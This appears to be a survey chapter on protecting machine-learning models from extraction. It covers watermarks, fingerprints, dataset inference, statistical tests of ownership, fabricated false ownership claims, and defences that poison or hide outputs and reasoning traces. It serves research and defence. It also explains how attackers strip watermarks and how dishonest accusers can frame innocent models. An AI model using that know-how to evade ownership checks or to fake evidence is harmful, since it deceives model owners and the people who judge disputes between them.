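Copying is easier to prove when the thief has stolen the model's files, because the copy contains all the target's weights, including any message the owner has written into them. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes several schemes of this kind and notes that a thief can easily erase the message by retraining the model. Such a message is useless against extraction through an API, because the attacker starts with other weights, often in another architecture, and trains the copy only on the target's answers. A watermark can reach that copy only through those answers.

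### Secret inputs with wrong labels

The usual watermark for a classifier is a trigger set, a collection of secret inputs that the owner pairs with deliberately wrong labels and adds to the training data. In a 2018 design by Adi and colleagues, the inputs are pictures unrelated to the model's task, each with a random label. An animal classifier might learn to label one abstract painting a frog and another a horse. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the same pictures through its API and counts how often it returns the planted labels. The owner needs no other access to the model.

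But an attacker who never asks about paintings never receives the planted labels. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show the effect with a tiny network. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1. As a watermark, it also answers "yes" whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. A positive score means "yes", and the scores are:

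| Input | Target's score | Copy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1 |
| Watermark (x₂ = −1) | x₁ | 0.96x₁ − 1 |

The copy learned only from ordinary inputs and imitates the target almost perfectly on them. On the watermark input, its score is never above −0.04, so its output is "no". The attacker has removed the watermark without knowing it existed.

The same thing happened in a real classifier of handwritten digits. The target gave the planted label for 99.98% of the trigger inputs, and a copy trained on its answers did so for 0.31%. Jia and colleagues found that the network used largely separate neurons for the watermark and for ordinary inputs. Ordinary queries don't activate the watermark neurons, so the answers carry no information about them.

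### How many matches are enough?

A copy may keep only part of even a good watermark, and an unrelated model will match some planted labels by chance. The owner therefore needs to know how many matches could plausibly occur by chance.

Suppose the owner has 100 secret inputs for a ten-class model, and an unrelated model would match each planted label with a probability of 10%. The owner expects about 10 matches from such a model, but the suspect gives 30. The probability of 30 or more matches by luck is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

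P(X ≥ 30) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 30 to 100

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k inputs match. The sum is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 41 million. The usual bell-curve approximation gives about one in 77 billion, which makes the evidence look nearly 2,000 times stronger than it is, so it is better to compute the sum exactly.

The result depends on several assumptions:

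- **The 10% is right.** If unrelated models really match 20% of the labels, the probability of 30 or more matches rises to 1.1%. This can happen when the trigger resembles its planted label. Jia and colleagues give the example of a horizontal line near the top of a handwritten 1, which makes it look like a 7 to any model.
- **The matches are independent.** Suppose the 100 inputs are ten pictures in ten slightly different versions, and a model always treats all the versions of a picture alike. Thirty matches then amount to three out of ten, which luck produces 7% of the time.
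- **The owner fixed the inputs and labels in advance and kept them secret.** An owner who chooses them after seeing the suspect's answers can get 100 matches from any model.
- **The owner ran one test.** With 1,000 unrelated suspects, the probability that at least one reaches 30 matches is about 1,000 times higher.

The result is the probability that an unrelated model would produce this evidence, not the probability that the accused is innocent, which also depends on everything else known about the case.

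A judge can measure the matching rate instead of assuming it. Liu and colleagues describe three ways to set the threshold. The judge can train unrelated models and use the highest score among them, which catches most copies but may wrongly flag another unrelated model that scores slightly higher. Using the lowest score among known copies reduces false accusations but misses altered copies. They consider an average over both groups the most sensible choice in practice.

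### Tying the watermark to the task

Jia and colleagues tried to make the watermark survive by having the target recognise it with the same neurons it uses for its real work. The owner might add a small white square to pictures of the digit 1 and teach the model to call them 9. During training, the owner minimises

CE − κ · Σ SNNL

CE is the ordinary classification error. SNNL, the soft nearest neighbour loss, is high when the network represents the marked 1s and the genuine 9s similarly. The owner adds it up over the network's layers. The weight κ sets how much accuracy the owner will risk for a stronger watermark. An attacker who copies how the target model recognises a 9 also partly copies its response to the white square.

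Jia and colleagues tested this against an attacker who queried the target model with the target's own training data, then trained a copy on the labels it returned. The table shows the share of trigger inputs that received the planted label, minus the same share for models with no watermark.

| Task | Ordinary watermark: target → copy | Entangled watermark: target → copy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.98% → 0.3% | 99.9% → 65.7% |
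| Clothing | 98.8% → 9.0% | 87.8% → 58.1% |
| Spoken words | 98.7% → 3.6% | 96.5% → 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9% → 7.8% | 25.7% → 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.4% → 8.3% | 67.9% → 21.6% |

The target lost 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average, though a deeper network for clothing lost about three. Attackers who deleted rarely used neurons to remove the watermark had to give up more than 40 points of accuracy to get the watermark below 20%.

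The entangled watermark is clearly better, but it is much weaker on the harder image tasks. Its survival on CIFAR-10 also varied by about 12 points between runs, so some copies would have shown hardly any trace of it. Jia and colleagues say that fewer than 100 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence. At that level, an owner could falsely accuse one unrelated model in twenty, so a serious dispute would need more queries. Later designs keep the basic idea. For example, *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes MEA-Defender, a 2024 design whose training objective has a similar term for blending the watermark into ordinary data.

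### Marking the answers

An owner can also leave the target model unchanged and alter a few of its answers. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) puts a filter between the model and its customers. The filter combines each query with a secret key to compute a number that looks random. If the number falls below a threshold, the filter swaps the most likely classes and returns a wrong answer. Repeating the query gives the same wrong answer, and the filter is designed to treat near-identical inputs alike so that customers can't detect the change by comparing answers to similar queries. A copy trained on the answers learns these errors, which then serve as the trigger set.

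Szyller and colleagues calculated how many altered answers each customer must receive. They assumed that the owner might test a suspect model against the altered answers of any of a million customers, and that a match required the suspect to reproduce at least half of one customer's set. To keep the total probability of a false match below 2⁻⁶⁴, they had to set the limit for each test a million times lower. A model with ten classes then needs 109 altered answers per customer, while one with 256 classes needs only 27, because an unrelated model is much less likely to give the same wrong answer by chance. Given the number of queries known attacks use, the owner would have to alter between 0.03% and 0.43% of all answers.

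They then ran two extraction attacks on six image classifiers. The copies reproduced between 71% and 100% of the altered answers, which was enough to identify every copy. The altered answers hardly affected the copies' accuracy, except for the copy of a digit classifier, which fell from 95% to 79%.

DAWN gives wrong answers to honest customers too, because it doesn't distinguish them from attackers. A photo-sorting service could tolerate one deliberate error in every 235 answers, the highest rate in these tests, but a medical laboratory probably couldn't. Attackers can also remove the watermark by training the copy further or by making a copy of the copy. In the tests, this worked without loss of accuracy when the attacker had unlimited genuine images, but failed when data was scarce.

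The owner can also use the marks to identify which customer's queries went into the copy, but only for small groups of accounts. The filter uses only the input to decide which answers to alter, so an attacker who splits the queries among many accounts still collects the same altered answers in total, with fewer in each account. Szyller and colleagues could identify 35 cooperating accounts on the 256-class model while keeping the loss of accuracy below 1%. Giving 27 altered answers to each of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's first report would take 648,000 altered answers, more than six times the number of queries in the whole test attack. As with other customer-specific marks, the owner would first have to link the accounts.

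### Fingerprints of a finished model

An owner who planted no watermark can look for inputs on which the target and its copies make the same unusual mistake. Many adversarial examples also fool unrelated models, so Lukas and colleagues searched for "conferrable" examples, which fool only the target and models derived from it. As Liu and colleagues explain, the owner trains some practice copies on the target's answers and some unrelated models on the true labels. The owner then adjusts each image until the target and the practice copies give a chosen wrong answer and the unrelated models don't.

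When Liu and colleagues rebuilt the method for CIFAR-10, the lowest-scoring copy matched 87% of the chosen answers and the highest-scoring unrelated model matched 28%. On ten classes from ImageNet, the figures were 46% and 14%. These copies started from the target's own weights, so a copy trained from scratch might score lower. The worked example also calls for caution, because an unrelated model with a 28% matching rate would reach 30 matches out of 100 more than a third of the time. Asokan points out that the method requires a lot of computation. Practice models for small pictures take minutes to train, but few owners of a large language model could afford to train the practice models they would need.

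Dataset inference looks for traces of the target's training data in a suspected copy. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (*Dataset Inference*, 2021) reason that every copy, however the attacker made it, has learned something from that data. A classifier tends to place its training examples further from the boundaries between classes than other examples, and a copy should inherit some of this extra distance.

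The test works through an API that returns only labels:

1. The owner takes some private training pictures and some public pictures that the target never saw.
2. For each picture, the owner adds more and more random noise in one direction until the suspect changes its answer, and records the distance. Repeating this in 30 directions gives 30 distances.
3. A small model, which the owner has trained on the target's own distances, turns the 30 numbers into a score for how much the picture looks like training data.
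4. A statistical test compares the average scores of the private and public pictures. If they differ enough, the owner declares the suspect stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

One picture gives almost no evidence, but the small differences add up over many pictures. With ten private pictures from CIFAR-10, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴ for a copy trained only on the target's labels, and 0.675 for an unrelated model. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the suspect had learned nothing from the private data. On CIFAR-100, ten pictures were too few to identify copies made through the API. In most settings, fewer than 50 were enough at a false positive rate of 1%. The owner doesn't have to retrain or change the target, so the method also works for models already on sale.

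The main objection is that training on similar data leaves similar traces in a model. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) shows in theory and in experiments that the test can flag an honest model trained on different examples from the same source. Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that this problem is serious. On a scale where 100 is the strongest evidence of theft, their highest-scoring unrelated CIFAR-10 model scored 90 and their lowest-scoring real copy scored 72.8, so any threshold low enough to catch that copy would also flag the unrelated model.

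Dataset inference suits owners whose data is unlike anyone else's. In a test without manipulation, it correctly found no link between a public collection of faces and Amazon's commercial face-recognition service. But an owner with unusual data, such as a hospital, may not be allowed to send private records to a suspect's API. An attacker can also hide the traces with further training. This lowers the copy's accuracy by 6 to 13 points, though fresh data may restore some of the loss.

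### Traces in a language model

A language model's answer has more room for a watermark than a class label does. The text watermarks described earlier use a secret key to make the model favour certain next words. A copy trained on enough of that text picks up the same preferences. Sander and colleagues (2024) call this "radioactivity" in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, because the watermarked text contaminates models trained on it.

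The owner tests for this by counting how often the suspect's choice of next word falls among the favoured ones. The count has to leave out repeats of the same phrase, because they aren't independent evidence. With access to the suspect's weights, Sander and colleagues detected training on watermarked text with a p-value below 10⁻⁵, even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. The signal is weaker when the owner can see only the suspect's output.

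An ordinary text watermark is designed to mark text, and a copy trained on that text picks it up as a side effect. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark designed to be detectable in the copy. The owner uses a stand-in for the copy to estimate which word choices would leave the most detectable trace after training, and the owner's model favours those choices. In tests on maths problems and general conversation, this gave stronger detection than earlier watermarks for the same loss of quality, even when the owner didn't know the copy's architecture.

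Attackers can still remove inherited watermarks. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested two methods: rewriting the answers before training on them, and counteracting the watermark in the finished copy. Both could remove the watermark completely, and the second also preserved most of what the copy had learned. A watermark may still expose attackers who don't suspect it or don't bother to remove it, but in an October 2026 benchmark the signals often failed to survive training. Failing to detect a watermark therefore doesn't rule out copying.

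A positive result can also have an innocent explanation. People publish chatbot answers on the web, and a developer who collects web pages for training will collect some of these answers. The test would show that the suspect model learned from the target's text, but not that the developer took that text from the API.

### Can a dishonest accuser fake the evidence?

The tests so far assume an honest owner and a dishonest suspect. Liu and colleagues studied what happens when the accuser is dishonest and the suspect is innocent. Instead of following the proper procedure, the accuser fills the trigger set with adversarial examples that fool almost any model trained for the same task, then registers them as a watermark or fingerprint. When a competitor later releases an independent model, that model gives the registered answers and looks like a copy.

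The accuser needs training data similar to the competitor's but doesn't need access to the competitor's model, which doesn't have to exist yet. The table compares the matching rate needed to judge a model a copy, using the averaged threshold, with the rate reached by models that weren't copies.

| Ownership test | CIFAR-10: needed | CIFAR-10: innocent model | Amazon's face service: needed | Amazon's face service: result |
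|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger set | 29.0% | 94.3% | 42.4% | 68.4% |
| Entangled watermark | 32.9% | 69.3% | 2.9% | 68.0% |
| DAWN | 38.5% | 69.3% | 26.0% | 68.0% |
| Conferrable examples | 57.5% | 94.3% | 28.5% | 68.4% |

False evidence also defeated dataset inference. Making it took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting the time to train a few practice models. On CIFAR-10, even an accuser whose own model was 75% accurate could claim a competitor's model that was 86.3% accurate.

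*FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in other fingerprints. After the attack, independent models looked about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did. To fix this, the paper proposes a targeted fingerprint, which compares the suspect's outputs with a specific signature.

These results invalidate the 10% assumption in the worked example. The binomial formula is still correct, but it doesn't apply to a trigger set that the accuser chose so that every model would match it. Someone other than the accuser has to check how the evidence was produced.

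The simplest check is to run the accuser's trigger set on several models that the judge has trained independently. If those models also test as stolen, the judge can reject the claim. An accuser who has studied the judge's models could try to craft evidence that doesn't implicate them, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how often anyone can bring a case, or making it expensive. The judge could also create the trigger set. For watermarks, every owner would have to go to the judge before every release, which Asokan calls a bottleneck. For most fingerprints, the judge needs to act only after a dispute begins.

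Honest developers can also make their models harder to frame as copies by training them to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this cut false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training and can conflict with the developer's own watermark. Liu and colleagues consider finding an efficient, general remedy an open problem.

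### Registering evidence before a dispute

If an owner produces a trigger set only after a rival model appears, others may suspect the owner of building it around that model's answers. The owner can remove that suspicion by registering the model and the evidence before a rival appears. To register them, the owner computes a cryptographic hash of each, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. The owner then publishes the hashes somewhere that records the date and doesn't allow later changes.

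Szyller and colleagues describe how a judge would use such a register in a case about DAWN:

1. The owner privately gives the judge the target model and the trigger set for one customer.
2. The judge computes their hashes, finds both in the register and confirms that the owner registered the model first.
3. The judge sends the trigger inputs to the suspect's API and counts the matches.
4. The judge sends the same inputs to the target and confirms that its unaltered answers are different.

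The accused can reply by giving the judge the suspect model. If its hash was registered before the target's, the judge treats it as the original. Both sides must trust the judge to keep their models secret and report the result correctly. Szyller and colleagues suggest that a program in a trusted execution environment could act as the judge.

A fingerprint needs less preparation. The owner can register a timestamped hash of the model now and let the judge choose the test inputs if a dispute arises. Registering the hash takes almost no effort, yet Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

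Registration proves whose claim came first, which settles many disputes over who owns a model. It doesn't prove that the second model derives from the first, and the false accusers above had registered their evidence early enough. A thief can also benefit by registering a stolen model before its owner does.

A company that hosts other people's models could both register them and judge claims of copying. Lounici (2022), in *Watermarking Machine Learning Models*, compares this with YouTube's Content ID, which checks new uploads against stored fingerprints, and considers protecting whoever registers a model first. The company could remove a copy without waiting for a court, but only from its own service.

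### When proof is useless

A copy that stays private is out of reach of all these tests, and Szyller and colleagues exclude that case from DAWN's aims.

The owner may also struggle to send a public copy enough queries to test it. DAWN's test takes between 27 and 109 queries per customer, but dataset inference can take nearly 30,000 for 100 pictures, and the suspect's own monitoring could flag that traffic as an extraction attack. The suspect may limit queries, close the owner's account or refuse to answer strange inputs. A court can order access to the weights, but the owner first needs enough evidence to get the case that far.

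The owner also needs someone who will act on the result. If the developer of the copy is in a country whose courts won't hear the claim, and publishes the weights for anyone to download, even a perfect match changes little. The owner may still persuade customers or hosting companies to avoid the copy.

### What claim does a positive test support?

A positive test supports a factual claim, such as that one model learned from another's answers, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The owner still has to show how the accused got the answers and why that was unlawful. Lederer and colleagues note that the burden of proof generally lies with the rights owner.

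The most direct claim is breach of the terms of service, if the owner can show that the accused agreed to them. DAWN fits this claim best, because a match traces back to a particular customer's queries. A text watermark that uses the same key for every customer can't identify which one was responsible, so the owner would also need account records.

Claims that don't depend on a contract are less certain. Maini and colleagues cite legal scholars who think that extraction could fall under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Two months after their paper appeared, the Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States*, so it no longer covers people who only misuse access they are entitled to. US trade secret law is also difficult for an owner to use, because it doesn't count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, and the accused could argue that querying a public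 service is reverse engineering.

Dataset inference flags any model trained on the owner's private data, even if its developer never queried the target. That could help an owner whose data has leaked, but in an extraction case the accused could reply that both models were trained on data from the same source.

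## How can an owner make the model's answers less useful for training a copy?

An owner can alter the model's answers so that a copy trained on them performs worse, a defence called output perturbation. Unlike an ownership test, it can work even if the attacker keeps the copy private. Splitting the queries among thousands of accounts doesn't help the attacker if the owner alters every answer. But honest customers then receive altered answers too, and most of the debate over output perturbation is about how much less useful the answers become to them.

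### Returning less detail

The owner of a classifier can round the scores, show only those of the most likely classes, or return the top label alone. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested the last option, which withholds the most, in *Prediction Poisoning*. They copied image classifiers using Knockoff Nets, an attack that queries the model with images from other datasets, and sent 50,000 queries to each classifier. Withholding the scores reduced the copy's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but by as much as 23.4 points for a classifier of 200 bird species.

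The number of classes probably explains the difference. A model's scores for 200 similar bird species show which species look alike, and returning only the label withholds that information. Scores for ten classes as distinct as "ship" and "frog" reveal less in the first place. Rounded scores still reveal the top class, so rounding can hardly protect better than returning only the label.

Customers who need only a label lose nothing if the owner withholds confidence scores. But a clinic that sorts scans with a classifier needs to know whether the model's confidence was 51% or 99%, so rounded scores would be much more useful to it than none.

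The reverse sigmoid, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, returns all the scores and keeps the top class on top, but it moves the scores closer together and makes the original values of the others ambiguous. Orekondy and colleagues measured this flattening on handwritten digits using entropy, which is higher when the scores are more even. Ten equal scores have an entropy of 3.32 bits, and the altered answers averaged 3.02 at one setting, so a customer would learn little from them beyond the label.

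### Steering the copy's training off course

In prediction poisoning, Orekondy and colleagues' own defence, the owner chooses the false scores more carefully. The thief trains the copy in small steps, and each answer sets the direction of a step. The owner looks for an answer that is close to the true one but turns the step as far as possible from the direction the true answer would give.

For a given input, let gₖ be the direction in which the copy's weights must move to raise its log-probability for class k. If the attacker trains on the answer ỹ = (ỹ₁, …, ỹ_K), the copy moves in the direction

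d(ỹ) = ỹ₁g₁ + ỹ₂g₂ + … + ỹ_K g_K

With y as the true answer, the owner chooses ỹ to maximise

‖ d(ỹ)/‖d(ỹ)‖ − d(y)/‖d(y)‖ ‖²

subject to these conditions:

- the numbers in ỹ are probabilities that add up to 1;
- the total change, |ỹ₁ − y₁| + … + |ỹ_K − y_K|, is at most ε;
- if the owner wishes, the top class stays the same.

Dividing each direction by its length removes any difference in length, so the quantity equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two directions.

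Suppose the true answer for a picture is 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% lorry, and the copy has only two weights. Let the directions be (1, 0) for cat, (−1, 2) for dog and (0, −2) for lorry. The true answer moves the copy's weights by 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (−1, 2) + 0.1 × (0, −2) = (0.5, 0.2). The owner allows a total change of 0.4 to the answer, enough to shift 20 percentage points from one class to another, and requires cat to remain the most likely class.

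| Answer sent (cat, dog, lorry) | Direction of the copy's step | Angle from the proper direction |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% (true) | (0.5, 0.2) | 0° |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | (0.3, −0.2) | 55° |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | (0.1, 0.6) | 59° |
| 70%, 0%, 30% | (0.7, −0.6) | 62° |

The last answer is the best available. It moves all of the dog's probability to the lorry, and the customer still sees "cat, 70%".

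An attacker can get around this defence by ignoring the scores and training only on the label "cat". This is equivalent to training on the answer (100%, 0%, 0%), which moves the copy in the direction (1, 0), only 22° from the proper one. All four answers in the table have the same top label, so this attacker learns the same thing from any of them. Any other defence that leaves the top label unchanged, including the reverse sigmoid, has the same weakness.

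In experiments, when prediction poisoning preserved the top label, attackers who used only labels recovered up to the full accuracy of a copy of an undefended model. A version that may change the top label still reduced the accuracy of these attackers' copies by about nine points, but it gives some customers wrong answers.

This second version did well against attackers who used the scores. On handwritten digits, it reduced the accuracy of a Knockoff copy from 99.1% to 69.8% and that of a copy made from altered images from 87.3% to 35.7%, while the target lost less than one point. On the bird classifier, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the target lost two points. Random noise strong enough to push the digit copy below 70% roughly halved the target's accuracy.

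The owner can add prediction poisoning to a finished classifier without retraining it. The owner doesn't have the attacker's copy, so they calculate the directions from a stand-in network, and an untrained one with random weights worked best. To avoid a full search, the owner can find the extreme answer that turns the attacker's training step furthest, then move from the true answer towards that answer until the change reaches the allowed limit. In the example, this gives 60% cat, 10% dog and 30% lorry, and an angle of 60°.

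The turn is smaller in real networks. On CIFAR-10, it averaged about 25° at settings that kept the target reasonably accurate, even in a test where the owner knew the copy's weights exactly. A turn of that size slows the copy's learning but doesn't reverse it.

### Withholding a language model's reasoning

A language model's final answer corresponds to a classifier's label, and the reasoning trace before it carries extra information, as a classifier's scores do. A provider can withhold or summarise the trace, just as it can with scores. It needs a model to write the summaries, but it doesn't need to know anything about the attacker.

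Several providers already make their models' answers less useful for training a copy. Libon and colleagues name OpenAI, which shows only summaries of its o-series models' reasoning, and Anthropic, which introduced summaries with Claude 4. They also describe a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The code showed that Anthropic summarised the assistant's reasoning between tool uses, and that the API silently added made-up tools to the model's instructions.

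In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured how much reasoning traces help an attacker. They trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, on the output of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the small model solved 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on traces. On MATH, a harder set, it solved 11.3% without traces and 12% to 16% with them. Withholding the traces therefore protects a great deal on the easier problems but little on the harder ones, because this small model couldn't learn much from the harder problems' traces anyway.

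Summaries taught the small model less than full reasoning did, but still a useful amount. Withheld reasoning may also be exposed. In August 2026, researchers recovered reasoning that providers had hidden.

Customers can no longer check how the model reached its answer. Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, add that a summary can misstate the original reasoning or leave out important steps, so even a customer who reads it carefully may be misled.

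### Choosing words that teach badly

The owner can also show the reasoning but make it bad training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this while the model writes. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. Antidistillation sampling changes the odds in favour of tokens that would harm a copy:

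probability of token t ∝ exp( log p(t)/τ + λ · Δ(t) )

Here p(t) is the target's own probability for the token, and the temperature τ controls how often the target picks unlikely tokens. Δ(t) estimates the harm to a copy, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

To estimate Δ(t), the owner uses a small stand-in for the copy and a second version of it, whose weights the owner has moved slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task:

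Δ(t) = [ log p_worse(t) − log p_stand-in(t) ] / ε

where ε is the size of the move. If the worse version favours a token, training on that token should make a copy worse. This works because two rates are equal: how fast the token becomes likelier as the model gets worse, and how fast the model gets worse as training makes the token likelier. Without this shortcut, the owner would have to train the stand-in on every token in the vocabulary and test the result each time. With it, each step takes two runs of a small model.

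Suppose the target gives "First" a probability of 60% and "Hmm" 40%, with τ = 1. If λΔ is −0.5 for "First" and +0.5 for "Hmm", the new probabilities are 36% and 64%, so "Hmm" becomes the more likely word.

The stand-in doesn't have to resemble the real copy closely. Savani and colleagues used a Qwen model as the stand-in and a Llama model as the copy. With the defence set so that the target still solved 70% of problems, the copy did worse than a model that had never seen the target's answers. Random sampling at a high temperature had the same effect only when the target's accuracy fell to 20%.

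The published traces show what a customer would see. At a strength where the target was 82% accurate, its reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet is readable, apart from a stray "beverage" and an unexplained "Stingy Betty". At a strength where accuracy was 71%, its reasoning about a painter's sales starts by repeating the word "fiber" and includes an apology that it can only help with an unrelated computing task. It then gives the correct total of $1,200, but few customers would trust that answer.

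Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the distortion into the model. They retrain only its last layer, which scores the possible next tokens. In simplified form, the owner minimises

CE − λ · KL(target ‖ stand-in)

As with the nasty teacher, the first term keeps the model accurate and the second pushes its probabilities away from those of another network, in this case a likely copy. The second term applies only to the reasoning, so training doesn't distort the final answer. The owner needs the target's weights and at least one stand-in, preferably with the same vocabulary. Training took 100 steps, and the finished model answers as fast as before.

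The usable range of the weight λ is narrow. At 0.00001 the protection was modest, at 0.00003 it was strong, and at 0.0001 the defended model itself stopped working. The defended model's reasoning is typically coherent but includes extra doubts and needless checks. In a failure that Li and colleagues describe as rare, the model mixed languages and wrote meaningless phrases before giving the correct answer.

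### Editing the reasoning afterwards

An owner can also let the model reason normally and rewrite its reasoning before the customer sees it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues instruct a second language model to rewrite each reasoning trace so that it is less useful for training, while keeping the answer correct. Another model proposes candidate instructions. The owner trains stand-in copies on the rewritten traces and keeps the instruction that most reduces the copies' performance. This requires no access to the target's weights.

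Rewriting the target's answers with a second model reduced a copy's accuracy by up to 61.3%. It also made the target more accurate, by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the second model corrected the target's mistakes. The second model had about 120 billion parameters, while the target had seven billion. The owner of a leading model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, so this gain in accuracy would probably disappear.

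Allouah and colleagues found a more serious problem in the GSM8K traces that Ma's team had published. Across 5,231 examples, rewriting had cut the median length from 240 words to two, and 71.7% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. For most of these problems, the method had in effect withheld the reasoning. This also weakens one of the team's tests against adaptive attackers. Paraphrasing the traces didn't help the copy, but a paraphrase can't restore missing steps. *Antidistillation is Cheap* provides somewhat better evidence that a defence can survive paraphrasing. Its defence corrupts the style of the reasoning, and a program that reworded and reordered whole paragraphs didn't undo the damage.

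TraceGuard, a method from Hartman and colleagues, makes a smaller change. It deletes up to a fixed number of sentences that begin with words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alright" from the trace. Earlier research had found that a few sentences in a trace have much more influence on the final answer than the rest. Most of them set out a plan or express doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", and few contain calculations. TraceGuard needs only the text of the trace, with no stand-in copy or second model, but it doesn't work if the target doesn't use such opening words.

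The next table gives results for attackers who train on the answers as they receive them. The figures for antidistillation sampling come from Allouah and colleagues. All the targets had seven billion parameters, and the copies were Llama models with one or three billion.

| Defence | What the owner needs | Copy's accuracy | Target's accuracy | What else customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Control over each token; a stand-in copy | 57% → 34% (GSM8K) | 87% → 82% | Some readable reasoning; answers take 2.9 times as long |
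| DOGe | The target's weights; a stand-in copy | Down 13 points (GSM8K) | Up 1.5 points | Clear, direct reasoning |
| Trace rewriting | A second model; stand-in copies for tuning | 58% → 9% (GSM8K) | 89% → 92% | Often nearly all the reasoning |
| TraceGuard | Only the text | 21% → 16% (MATH) | 67%, unchanged | Signs of doubt and changes of plan |

To get its result, TraceGuard deleted up to 50 sentences from each trace, about 35% of the text. A careful reader could have used those sentences to see where the model was unsure. The target's accuracy stays the same because TraceGuard doesn't change the final answer, so the accuracy column doesn't measure this loss.

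DOGe also had a small cost outside mathematics. The target lost 2.4 points on a set of science questions, while the copy lost 18.9.

### Can an answer help a customer but not a copy?

The main objection to all these defences is that whatever makes an answer useful to a customer also makes it useful for training a copy. For example, a clear explanation teaches both the customer and the copy. If that is right, the owner can only choose how much less useful to make the answers for both.

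DOGe, trace rewriting and TraceGuard try to preserve the model's final answer while spoiling the reasoning that leads to it. They assume that a customer who asks for a total wants only the number, while a copy learns mostly from the steps. This assumption is convincing for the questions in their tests, which have short answers that a program can check. It is much weaker for a pupil who wants to understand algebra or a programmer who wants to know why the code failed, because they need the explanation itself. An essay or a computer program has no separate final answer to preserve.

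Another reply is that a person reads an answer once, while a copy trains on thousands, so a pattern too faint to bother a reader could still mislead the copy. But the attacker can also search those thousands of answers for the pattern. Hartman and colleagues therefore argue for changing as little as possible. They show that if an owner adds random noise of average squared size σ² to the scores of k tokens, the expected KL divergence from the target's normal output is at most kσ²/2, a limit that grows in proportion to the number of altered tokens. This result applies to random noise, and they have only a looser, related one for deleted text.

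TraceGuard changed the meaning of traces less than antidistillation sampling did. On a scale where zero means identical meaning, its traces were 0.20 to 0.27 away from the originals, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 for antidistillation sampling. But TraceGuard's traces were less predictable to another language model, so which defence is easier to notice depends on whether the attacker looks for changed meaning or unpredictable text.

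A defence can be worthwhile even if the objection is partly right. As with classifiers, the copy should be judged against the best model the attacker could build without the target. If the attacker is a company that could distil an open model for free instead, even mild damage to the copy might remove the advantage of stealing.

Libon and colleagues tested this objection. When antidistillation sampling makes an answer wrong, an honest customer asks again. They estimated how many attempts such a customer would need and gave the attacker the same number. At the stronger settings, this was enough for the copy to recover nearly all of its lost accuracy. A stronger defence causes more wrong answers, so honest customers need more attempts, and an attacker can make just as many without standing out by number of requests.

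The same study shows how much a result depends on the assumed attacker. Antidistillation sampling reduced the copy's accuracy by about 40% when the attacker asked each question once and trained on the uncleaned answers, but by only a few per cent at milder settings when the attacker did some simple cleaning and had a larger query budget. One optional API feature also made a large difference, so an owner can't assume that a defence tested with one API will work with another.

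### Attackers who adapt

Allouah and colleagues describe the conflict as a game. Each answer has a value v, which is how much training on it would help a copy. The owner releases a version of the model that may differ from the original only by a set amount, and the attacker decides which of the released answers to emphasise, also within a limit. The owner tries to minimise the average value of the answers the attacker uses, and the attacker tries to maximise it. The owner's best response to a fixed attacker is

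released probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(−λv)

The attacker's best response is to do the opposite and give more weight to the answers with the highest v. Antidistillation sampling approximates the owner's rule using one particular measure of v.

That measure is slow to compute, so Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper one, the difference between the target's log-probability for an answer and a small stand-in's. The rule then becomes a blend of the two models, which they call a product of experts:

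released probability ∝ (target's probability)^(1−γ) × (stand-in's probability)^γ

In practice the owner applies this token by token. If the target gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, the small stand-in model gives them 30% and 70%, and γ is 0.5, then the released probabilities are 57% and 43%. The blend suppresses knowledge that the target has and the stand-in lacks, but that knowledge is also what customers pay for in a large model.

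They tested both defences against a naive attacker, who trains on all the answers equally, and an adaptive one, who favours the more useful answers. These are the results on GSM8K:

| Defence | Target's accuracy | Copy, naive attacker | Copy, adaptive attacker | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

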